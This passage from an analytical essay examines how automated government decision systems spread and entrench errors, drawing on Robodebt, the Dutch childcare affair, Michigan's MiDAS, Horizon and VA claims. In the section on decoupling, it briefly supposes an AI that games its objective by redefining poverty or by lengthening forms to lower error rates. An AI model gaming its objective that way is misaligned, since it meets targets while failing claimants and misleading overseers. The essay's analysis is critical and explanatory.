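*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to only 6 of 198 science questions, two of which were marking errors, and to none of 530 mathematics problems. The results differ partly because Chen also counts cases in which the models give different wrong answers. Such disagreement is useful because it can prompt staff to look more closely. But a decision to grant or refuse a benefit has only two outcomes, so models that get it wrong necessarily agree.

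Combining models can also make decisions less accurate. Chen tested every group of three models from a pool of 15. On harder questions, a group's majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best model, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar quality, three different models did better than three answers from the best single model, but only by about 2.7 points.

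Training may explain some of the similarity. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models, each from a different developer, choose between job applicants before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this agreement was sensible, since post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job. But eight of the ten also became less likely to call back older applicants, so training that improves models can also give many of them the same bias. After post-training, the share of applicants consistently rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

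Human reviewers may make more varied mistakes, but they can also share the same ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags likely errors in US food benefits for staff to review. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine, each independently of the others. Out of 1,000 errors, they would miss about 200, scattered at random. If all the reviewers had learned the same misreading of an income rule, they would miss every error of that kind, and a second review by their colleagues would miss them too.

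### When other offices rely on a wrong decision

*Propagation* is the spread of a wrong decision into other decisions that rely on its record. Suppose each wrong decision causes on average *m* further wrong ones, and each of those causes *m* more. Starting from *N* wrong decisions, the total is

N(1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = N / (1 − m), as long as m is below 1.

If each error causes an average of 0.8 more (*m* = 0.8), the benefits office's 9,000 errors cause another 7,200, which cause another 5,760, and so on until the total approaches 45,000. If *m* is exactly 1, every round adds another 9,000. If *m* is above 1, each round is bigger than the last. At 1.2, the tenth round alone adds about 56,000. Growth then continues until something outside the chain, such as a court order, stops it, or until there is no one left to affect.

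One can think of *m* as the number of offices that receive a record multiplied by the chance that each makes a wrong decision because of it. Four offices with a 20% chance each give 0.8. If better checking cut that chance to 10%, *m* would fall to 0.4 and the total to 15,000, a third of what it was. If the chance stayed at 20%, connecting a fifth office would raise *m* to 1, and the total would grow without limit. A government that links its databases may therefore see little harm from the first few connections and a great deal from the next.

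These totals count decisions, not people. The 45,000 decisions could all concern the original 9,000 claimants, at five each. A hypothetical claimant, Marta, shows how this might happen:

1. The benefits system wrongly flags Marta for fraud. It stops her housing benefit and demands €3,000 that she was in fact entitled to keep.
2. She can't pay, so the debt goes to a collection agency, which adds its fees. The agency's software checks whether she has paid, not whether she ever owed the money.
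3. The agency reports the debt to a credit register. Her bank's scoring system withdraws her overdraft, and her next rent payment fails.
4. She looks for a cheaper flat, but the letting agent's screening program finds a debt and a missed payment and rejects her.
5. She moves in with her sister and reports the new address late. The benefits system treats the late report as a sign of fraud and flags her again.

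Only the first decision rested on a false claim about Marta's conduct. The later ones relied on true facts, because the debt was unpaid, the rent was late, and she had moved. An auditor at the bank or the letting agency would find accurate data and a correctly applied rule. Withdrawing the original flag would not repair the damage, because the missed rent would still be on her record. To estimate *m* for a real chain like this, researchers would have to follow people through several offices whose staff rarely see one another's mistakes.

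Some real systems carry one result into many decisions. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, so a bad session could count against someone for most of a year. Without such a limit, a fraud flag can keep causing new decisions for as long as other offices can read it.

Cutting the links between databases would not stop every failure from spreading. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes the "Quant Meltdown" of August 2007, when one or more large investment funds had to sell shares quickly. The sales moved market prices, which caused losses at other funds with similar holdings, although the funds had no formal connection. Marta's missed rent would spread the harm in much the same way, because her landlord would notice the missing payment even without access to the benefits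 office's files.

### When decisions create their own evidence

*Feedback* occurs when a system's decisions create the data later used to justify them. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict, and gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default. The higher rate makes their loans harder to repay.

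In an invented example, a group of borrowers has a 6% risk of default at the ordinary rate and a 10% risk at the higher rate, which the bank charges anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. If its model predicts 10%, the bank charges the higher rate and 10% default. If the model predicts 6%, the bank charges the ordinary rate and 6% default. The first model causes two-thirds more defaults, but the bank might never notice because both models are accurate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes the same possibility, in which a model that predicted less risk would enable some apparently risky borrowers to repay.

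Institutions often respond to changing data by retraining their models. That would not help here, because the new data would confirm whichever prediction the bank had started with. The bank could discover its mistake by offering the ordinary rate to a random sample of the borrowers it considered risky.

Feedback can also turn a small chance difference in recorded fraud into a large one. For example, two districts might each have a fraud rate of 5% among benefit claims, but by chance the agency has recorded 12 cases in the first and 8 in the second. Each year, a system sends all 1,000 inspections to the district with more recorded fraud, and inspectors find 50 cases there. After five years, the agency has recorded 262 cases in the first district and still only 8 in the second. Although the inspectors reported every case honestly, fraud now appears over 30 times as common in the first district.

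The outcome depends on how the system uses the records. If it divided the inspections in proportion to recorded cases, it would send 600 to the first district and 400 to the second. Inspectors would find about 30 and 20 cases, bringing the totals to 42 and 28. The first district would still have 60% of recorded fraud, so on average the original mistake would persist without growing.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves, in a mathematical model, why software that tells police where to patrol can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes reported by the public weaken this feedback loop, because those reports depend less directly on where officers go, but they don't remove it. Changing the data that the software receives does remove it. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race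 and Gender* (2019) recounts research on PredPol, a policing program that marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots and was then trained on new arrests there.

In the fraud example, the agency could count cases per inspection instead of total cases. It would also need to carry out some inspections in the neglected district. A hundred inspections a year there would find about five cases, enough to suggest over time that the two districts have similar fraud rates. The agency would have to spend part of its budget on inspections that its own system rates as a waste.

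Hedden and Raghavan think the best argument against monoculture may be that it can keep people from exploring alternatives. They simulated people choosing between two options of unknown quality, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, people stopped trying it and never found out that it was better. Dividing people into separate groups that didn't share their records made this less likely, because one group might keep using an option that another had abandoned. One shared system could explore just as well if its designers made it try uncertain options, but an employer usually wants the best candidate now, not information that would help other employers later.

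The evidence on feedback comes mainly from statistical prediction models that learn from new outcomes. A language model doesn't normally change after each decision, so if it judges each claim afresh, it would not create this kind of loop by itself. An agency could create a loop by training the model on its past decisions or by giving it earlier case files as examples. Even without that training, the model would see Marta's earlier fraud flag if it read her file.

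### When errors do not compound

Many errors stay small. A forged safety certificate may affect one school roof without influencing another contract. If few offices reuse a decision, or if they check the underlying facts first, *m* may be only 0.1, and 9,000 errors grow to 10,000. Random overpayments and underpayments can cancel out in an agency's budget, but the people who were underpaid still receive too little.

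A higher interest rate helps to make the bank's prediction come true, but some predictions defeat themselves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the road becomes congested. When the app receives the new traffic data, it can send later drivers elsewhere. Similarly, extra patrols may deter crime in the neighbourhood where software predicted it.

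A self-defeating prediction can still mislead the institution that relies on it. In the worst case analysed in *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), predictions come true for the people in a model's data but fail for the wider population. A fraud system might look accurate on claimants it has already investigated but fail on new claimants who have learned what it flags and changed how they fill in the form. An agency that tested the system only on its old files would miss this failure.

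## What happened when governments automated decisions wrongly

Marta is invented, but inquiries, auditors and courts have documented real chains of harm like hers. Four well-known cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, Michigan's MiDAS software for unemployment claims and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings fortnight by fortnight, because what they earn in a fortnight affects what they may receive for it. The tax office's figure for the same income covers a whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services launched the scheme now known as Robodebt to find people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how it worked:

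1. The system took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to prove it, the agency demanded repayment.

Suppose that Dan earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then his job ends. For the other 13 fortnights he has no income, truthfully reports zero and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume that a claimant may earn A$100 a fortnight freely and then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. Dan owes nothing, but the system works from his yearly total of A$26,000:

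averaged income = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

supposed debt = 450 × 13 = A$5,850.

Dan would have to pay back 90% of the A$6,500 he was entitled to. Someone who claimed for the same 13 fortnights but earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year without reporting it would get the same bill, and hers would be correct. Both have the same yearly income, so no calculation based on that total alone could show which of them owed the money.

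*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later royal commission, explains that students were especially likely to be in Dan's position because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Dan could have cleared himself with payslips. But the scheme reached back to income from 2010–11, so by 2016 some people needed payslips more than five years old. Others could not answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

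By Christmas 2016 the Australian government was sending more than 20,000 Robodebt notices a week, the legal magazine LSJ reports. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

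In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services had legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 was one of 51 from that portfolio, and it mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly attacking the scheme as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct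 by the four other people it investigated. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions they had made to the commission.

Tribunals ruled against income averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. It ended only after a Federal Court ruling and advice from the Solicitor-General, both in 2019. That November, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The government later cancelled the debts and in 2020 reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims, according to The New Daily (2023).

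### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt produced false debts through faulty calculations, whereas the Dutch tax office often punished real mistakes disproportionately. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share of childcare costs, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It stopped their benefits without giving reasons, and it also treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion.

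Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes how parents had to repay every cent they had received, sometimes because of the smallest error. A parent who had received €20,000 and underpaid her own share by €300 could therefore owe €20,000. Checking her file more carefully would not have helped her, because she really had underpaid.

These demands ran from 2004 to 2019 and reached tens of thousands of parents. Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The debts may not have caused every removal, since some of these families may have had other troubles, but a large debt can easily create or worsen the kind of crisis that leads social workers to intervene.

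In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unparalleled wrong" and found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). A second parliamentary inquiry into how this could have happened held 40 public hearings and concluded that the courts had offered people no protection, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024). NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that the political climate had become so harsh that the hunt for fraud went on for years largely unnoticed.

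The remedy has also produced errors. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that about 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Officials had assumed that their records of letters sent to parents were incomplete, so they decided to believe parents who said they had never received one, according to NL Times (2026). The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

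### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports.

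Official reviews of Michigan's unemployment fraud findings produced very different error rates. When the state re-examined some of the findings in 2016, it found that 93% were wrong. The state auditor found that 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But in 2017, partway through a review of about 28,000 cases, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

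The appeals figure is a poor guide to the overall error rate, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. The 93% and the 47.5% come from different rounds of review, so neither is a reliable rate for all 53,633 cases. But even if the lowest figure, 47.5%, held for the whole 2017 review, about 13,300 of those 28,000 accusations were wrong.

The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to properly notify people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17 ran a series of reports on the system's faults. In autumn 2015, before the auditor published its findings, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the results. By then, MiDAS had been producing fraud findings for about two years.

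### Horizon

Horizon had the least formal authority of the four systems. It was accounting software, built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm, and it made no decisions about people. The Post Office began installing it in branches in about September 1999. Bugs sometimes made a branch's accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office then used its contracts with the postmasters who ran the branches to make them pay for the supposed loss. It also prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

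The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the Horizon software could produce false losses. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the system arrived. Williams found that, for all practical purposes, the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate.

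City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence, and that some 236 went to prison. Williams explains that an innocent person might plead guilty because prosecutors often charged both theft and false accounting. A defence lawyer would have had to advise that a theft conviction probably meant prison, while a plea to false accounting, if the prosecutor accepted it, probably did not. Each such plea also produced a conviction that seemed to confirm the software's figures, a version of the feedback that can trap a lender or a fraud inspector.

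A false shortfall could harm a postmaster for years. After a conviction, the Post Office might ask the court for a confiscation order, with more prison time for failing to pay. Some people went bankrupt, lost their shops, or moved away because neighbours believed they had stolen from the village post office. People who were acquitted also met hostility. Families have told the Post Office or the press that 13 people took their own lives because of Horizon. Williams had no medical evidence to determine whether Horizon caused these deaths, but he considers it a real possibility.

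The victims exposed the fault largely through their own efforts. In 2009 they formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and several members of Parliament took up their cause. About 555 claimants sued, and a judge accepted their main arguments in two rulings in 2019. The Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

Much larger payments followed, and by 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That was £65 million more than the end-of-July total in the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). A law passed in 2024 has quashed 611 convictions. Yet 174 people had not answered official letters asking about their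 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). A lawyer for claimants suggested that many were too traumatised or mistrustful to reply.

### The cases side by side

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or fault | Yearly income spread evenly over fortnights | Full repayment for small mistakes | Automated fraud findings, very often wrong | Bugs that created false shortfalls |
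| Purpose | Recovering overpaid benefits | Fighting benefit fraud | Deciding claims and finding fraud | Keeping branch accounts |
| People affected | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands of parents | At least 20,000 wrongly accused | About 1,000 convicted; over 14,000 compensated |
| Time until it stopped | About 5 years from the legal advice | Demands ran for about 15 years | About 2 years from launch to promised staff checks | About 14 years from first complaints to the Post Office's last prosecutions |
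| Who exposed it | Public critics, then the courts | Parliamentary inquiries set out the full extent | Local reporters and the state auditor | Postmasters, with help from MPs and the High Court |
| Further harm | Debt collection, distress | Lost homes, broken families | Heavy fines, missed appeals | Prison, bankruptcy, possibly suicide |
| Redress | A$1.2 billion settlement (2020) | Payments, about 20,000 of them reportedly mistaken (2026) | Nearly half of the findings reviewed in early 2017 reversed | £1,731 million (September 2026) |

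The row on time compares cases that ended quite differently. Australia abandoned its rule, whereas Michigan kept MiDAS and promised to have people check it. A later version of Horizon was still running in post offices when Williams reported in 2025. Horizon's victims waited about 20 years, counting up to the 2019 rulings, when a court accepted that the data could be wrong.

The formula that gave 9,000 wrong decisions also has a weakness, because it assumed that an error ended once somebody noticed it. The dates show that in Australia and Britain somebody had noticed the problem before the system launched. For Robodebt and Horizon, the delay that mattered was the time until someone who knew about the fault was able, or willing, to stop it.

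### What recurs, and where it doesn't

People in all four cases had trouble clearing themselves, but only Robodebt officially required them to disprove the automated result. Horizon's victims faced a similar burden in practice. The prosecution has to prove its case in a criminal court, but prosecutors presented the software's figures as proof that money was missing, so the accused had to explain a loss that had never happened. Between 50 and 60 people were still acquitted.

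The Dutch and Michigan cases fit less well. Some Dutch parents were given no reasons, so they had nothing specific to disprove, while others had made small mistakes and could not prove otherwise. In Michigan, people who appealed usually won. The main obstacle was learning about the accusation before the deadline, so clearer letters might have prevented much of the harm even without better software.

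Institutions can also keep a faulty system running by treating each complaint as isolated. Horizon is the best example, since a shortfall in one branch looked like that branch's problem and the Post Office denied for years that the software was to blame. Robodebt followed this pattern at first, because a tribunal could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule that had produced it. By the end of 2016, however, nobody in the government could have thought the complaints were isolated. The scheme survived another three years for other reasons, including that the Ombudsman was misled.

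In the Netherlands, widespread suspicion of parents seems to have mattered more than any failure to connect complaints. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that the second inquiry found MPs, the legal system, the agencies and the media had all contributed to this suspicion. A parent who protested sounded like a fraudster making excuses. A failure to connect complaints hardly explains the Michigan case, because the agency promised to change its procedure while reporters were still pursuing the story.

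The evidence that financial targets caused these scandals is uneven, though the explanation is popular. The evidence is strongest for Robodebt, which the government adopted as a budget measure to recover overpayments. A tally of money recovered would not distinguish Dan's A$5,850 from a real debt, so raising more false debts would make the system seem more successful. The Dutch hunt for fraud had a similar logic, though the inquiries put more weight on political pressure than on any sum of money. Michigan stood to gain from the fines, which were owed to the state, but that doesn't prove anyone set a target. The Post Office collected real money for imaginary losses, but it was most stubborn in defending the reputation of its data.

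Some of the people who were supposed to check these systems relied on information from the institutions that ran them. The Ombudsman depended on officials for an account of Robodebt, and one of them gave a false one. Criminal courts depended on the Post Office to tell them whether Horizon was reliable. The AI supervisor of the newsroom snack shop had the same weakness. Michigan's auditor, by contrast, could look at the outcomes of appeals, which were damning regardless of what the agency said about its software.

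### What carries over to AI

A serious objection to using these cases as evidence about AI is that the failures didn't require it. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, Horizon was ordinary accounting software with bugs, and officials could have applied the Dutch repayment rule on paper. No attacker hid instructions in documents, and no model developed a tendency its makers hadn't intended. In several cases, people with authority knew about the problem and carried on.

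Bill Browne makes a sharp version of this argument in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026). He writes that even an early ChatGPT could have spotted the flaw in Robodebt, and that people, "in their cruelty and indifference", chose the scheme. That seems right. A current language model that had Dan's payslips would probably have worked out that he owed nothing, and a model asked to review the policy in 2015 might have given the same warning as the lawyers. Michigan's 93% error rate can't be used to estimate how often a language model would wrongly accuse people of fraud.

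The four cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for how badly they went. If another agency found and corrected a faulty formula within a week, no royal commission investigated it. We therefore can't infer from these cases how often automated decisions go wrong, or how often institutions correct them quickly.

Despite this objection, the software still mattered. Browne himself points out that automated data-matching made Robodebt possible. If a careful official had needed one hour to obtain and read the payslips in each case, checking 20,000 cases a week would have taken more than 500 full-time staff. Their wages would have made the scheme less attractive, and some of them would surely have noticed that they kept finding people who owed nothing.

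Most of the later harm would have followed no matter what caused the first error. A debt collector can chase Dan without knowing whether a formula or a language model produced the figure, and a court can accept a shortfall as proof of theft without knowing what kind of system reported it. These cases are therefore better evidence about how institutions handle a wrong output than about how a modern model behaves.

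A language model might make the repair harder. Robodebt's mistake was a single rule, so once the government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that relied on it and cancel them together. If a model had judged 433,000 people by a vague preference that nobody had written down, there would be no single rule to correct, and investigators might have to reopen the files one by one. On the other hand, a model could have been used to read each person's explanation and request the missing payslip, which the averaging formula could not do.

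The best-documented recent failure involving a language model is the US government's use of ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants. A judge ruled against the government after about 13 months, which is quick compared with Horizon. The scholars knew immediately that they had lost their grants and were able to sue, whereas many people in Michigan found out too late to appeal.

Browne's other examples are milder because they concern advice. In Tasmania, the state Treasury questioned a luxury hotel developer's claims about how many jobs its project would create. Two other government offices said they had found the numbers "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Officials were already using a chatbot's answer to set aside a warning from the people whose job was to check the figures. In the other example, the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report full of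 AI-introduced errors and offered a refund of A$98,000. Nobody lost a benefit or went to prison in either case.

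## How a system can meet its targets and stop serving the people it governs

The more false debts Robodebt raised, the better it looked when judged by the money it recovered. An AI system can similarly meet its targets while failing the people it governs, even if it makes no calculation errors and breaks no rules.

*Decoupling* occurs when a governing system keeps meeting its *formal objectives* but its decisions no longer respond to the needs or wishes of the people it governs. A formal objective is a measurable target that the system's owners instruct or train it to meet, such as an error rate below 3% or a decision within 30 days.

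When a system misses its targets, somebody will probably notice. A decoupled system is harder to detect because it meets its targets even though its decisions don't respond to people's needs. One has to ask what would happen if those needs changed. Suppose rents in a city double. A responsive housing-benefit system would grant more hardship claims, or officials would see the letters piling up and raise the limit. A decoupled system would go on paying the same people the same amounts, and would still meet its targets for paying within 30 days and making few errors.

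Decoupling describes how a system treats the people it governs as a group over time, and it is a matter of degree. Refusing a claimant is not decoupling in itself, because people may want money that the law doesn't allow them. A system can also decouple without being compromised, for example by exactly following a legal mandate that no longer fits people's lives.

### A falling error rate

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a benefit and 90,000 of them are entitled to it. The system's target is to keep down the share of recipients who are not entitled, so it starts to require more documents.

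| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people paid | 85,500 | 63,000 |
| Other people paid | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of recipients not entitled | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Entitled people left unpaid | 4,500 | 27,000 |

The error rate fell from 4.5% (4,000 / 89,500) to 1.6% (1,000 / 64,000), and a minister could truthfully announce a drop of almost two-thirds. But requiring the extra documents kept out 22,500 entitled people to stop 3,000 wrong payments.

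Complaints can fall too, if people can appeal only against a decision on a completed application. Say that at first every applicant completed the form, so all 4,500 entitled people who went unpaid had a refusal they could challenge, and one in ten did, making 450 appeals. Under the new rules, 27,000 entitled people go unpaid. Perhaps 25,000 of them never manage to complete the form, and the system refuses the other 2,000. If one in ten of those refused appeals, there are 200 appeals, less than half as many as before, although six times as many entitled people are without their money.

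So far this is only a bad policy. If officials find out about the 27,000 and stop requiring the extra documents, the service is still responding to people. It is decoupled if what happens to those people doesn't affect what the system does next, while everyone who reads the error rate remains satisfied with it.

### Related ideas

Decoupling is easily confused with *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

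Before anyone set a target, the benefits offices with the lowest error rates were probably the ones that read files most carefully, which also helps entitled people. Once the error rate is the target, an office can also lower it by making the form longer. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a correlation between a measure and a goal doesn't show that optimizing the measure will serve the goal. They add that not every measure becomes harmful under pressure, so designers have to test each one under the pressure it will face.

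*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes two ways in which strong pressure to improve a measure can break its link to the real goal. In "weak" Goodhart, further gains on the measure stop bringing any gain in the goal, and in "strong" Goodhart, they make things worse. Which one occurs depends on the cases with the most extreme scores. For example, if the lowest error rates come mostly from offices that drive applicants away, a government that rewards the lowest rate will reward the worst offices.

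Goodhart's law is a common cause of decoupling, but each can occur without the other. An office that abandons a misleading measure after a year has experienced Goodhart's law but is still responding to people. A system can also gradually stop meeting people's needs because their lives have changed, even if nobody has optimized for any measure.

A system engages in *specification gaming* when it satisfies the wording of its objective in a way its designers didn't intend. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) imagines an AI that is told to eliminate poverty and redefines the word. In the benefits example, an AI might have discovered for itself that longer forms reduce errors, which would be specification gaming, or a manager might have ordered the longer forms in good faith. The service could become decoupled either way. Capture requires an insider who uses the system for private ends, whereas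 decoupling can happen without anyone gaining from it.

Sociologists already use "decoupling" in a different sense, for a gap between an organisation's official policy and what its staff do. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that schools, hospitals and public agencies adopt official structures because society expects them to, then keep those structures apart from the daily work. Such organisations also avoid looking closely at results. Hospitals, for instance, try to ignore information on cure rates. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that a gap between means and ends now matters more than the one between policy and practice. An organisation with this gap does what its policy prescribes without achieving the policy's purpose.

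A decoupled governing system has the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe, except that the neglected ends are those of the people it governs. Automation might even replace a gap between policy and practice with this one. Meyer and Rowan note that staff in loosely controlled organisations often make things work informally, sometimes against the rules. If a clerk accepts a landlord's letter instead of the official form, the clerk departs from policy, but an entitled claimant gets her money. A system that applied the policy perfectly would turn her away.

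### People who give up

The error rate in the example covers only recipients, so it leaves out anyone who gives up. An overloaded call centre was enough to cause something similar in Missouri with SNAP, the main US food-aid programme. In one month of 2023, the state denied half of all applicants because they had not completed an interview. According to the court ruling quoted in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), the sole cause was the system's failure to offer them a reasonable opportunity to do so. Many people who lose benefits through missed interviews or mistakes on forms are eligible. Yet the denials were correct under the rules, because the applicants had not done the interview.

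Eligible people forgo an estimated $140 billion or more in benefits a year across all US federal programmes. This figure is widely quoted but weakly sourced. GAO's *Administrative Burden* (2025) takes it from the White House budget office, and the footnote leads to a 2023 book by Matthew Desmond. But the $186 billion total for federal payment errors, reported in the Manchester Times' *$186 billion in federal payment errors likely an undercount*, comes from official estimates for individual programmes. The US government evidently takes more care to measure money it pays wrongly than money people never claim, and the benefits example has the same gap in measurement.

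But the $140 billion does not prove decoupling, because it covers many programmes whose problems mostly have nothing to do with AI, and because some people know about a benefit and decide against it. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) studies WIC, which provides food aid for mothers and young children, and treats joining as two steps, noticing the programme and then choosing it. If 80 of 100 eligible families notice it and 60 join, a reminder could help the 20 who never noticed but might do nothing for the 20 who declined. The choice to decline is also hard to interpret, since a family may make it because the forms are so long.

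To check whether a system is meeting its target while failing the people it governs, an agency could take a random sample of people who abandoned an application or never made one, and use tax and population records to work out what they were entitled to. If the share of entitled people who go without rises while the error rate falls, the target is leaving those people out.

### Marking its own work

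A system can also produce the data its owners use to judge it. Suppose a fraud model refuses every claim from people paid in cash. Because the agency pays none of these claims, it never finds out how many were honest, and its records show no fraud losses among cash workers, which looks like a success. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem, in which an institution sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. A judge deciding bail, for instance, learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if she releases them. Training a new model on the accepted cases alone can lead it to optimize the wrong objective.

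An agency could reveal the problem by paying a few randomly chosen claims that the model would refuse. The same kind of test would work for the lender who charges risky borrowers too much. An agency that can't do this could have outsiders use the original records to decide a random sample of cases again, including refusals that nobody appealed. If they find far more errors than the system's own quality score suggests, the score is no longer good evidence of the system's accuracy.

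### Faster decisions for veterans

Recent figures from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which compensates veterans for injuries and illnesses connected with their service, are the best current case for testing these ideas. In December 2021 the VA introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that gathers a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and writes a summary. The tool also judges whether the file is complete and orders a medical examination if it isn't. A VA official told Congress in July 2026 that trained employees then decide every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The tool therefore mostly informs their decisions, but it has some authority of its own over the evidence.

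The average time to process a claim fell from 141 days to 81, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies*, and by October 2026 it was down to 69, as Keller, in *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims*, reports. FedTech also gives two accuracy rates, 94% by issue and 83% by claim. An issue is one medical condition, and a claim often covers several. If every claim covered three conditions and mistakes fell at random, 94% accuracy on each would give

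0.94³ ≈ 0.83,

so the two rates could easily describe the same work. The gap is also older than the tool. In 2013 a VA official gave the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee rates of 97% by issue and about 90% by claim.

Which rate officials quote still matters. VA emphasises the 94%, but a veteran with three conditions cares whether the whole claim is right. If the 83% rate for whole claims applied to all 3.11 million claims VA completed in fiscal 2026, about 530,000 would have contained an error. Some of those errors would have favoured the veteran or made no difference to the payment.

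The measure of speed has a similar weakness. In NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, several employees say that an appeal resets the clock to zero. If VA wrongly refuses a veteran after 60 days and grants the claim on appeal 200 days later, he has waited 260 days, but the original decision still counts as fast. VA also checks its own accuracy with a limited checklist. An official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that her auditors, who compare decisions with the law and department policy, find a higher error rate than VA does.

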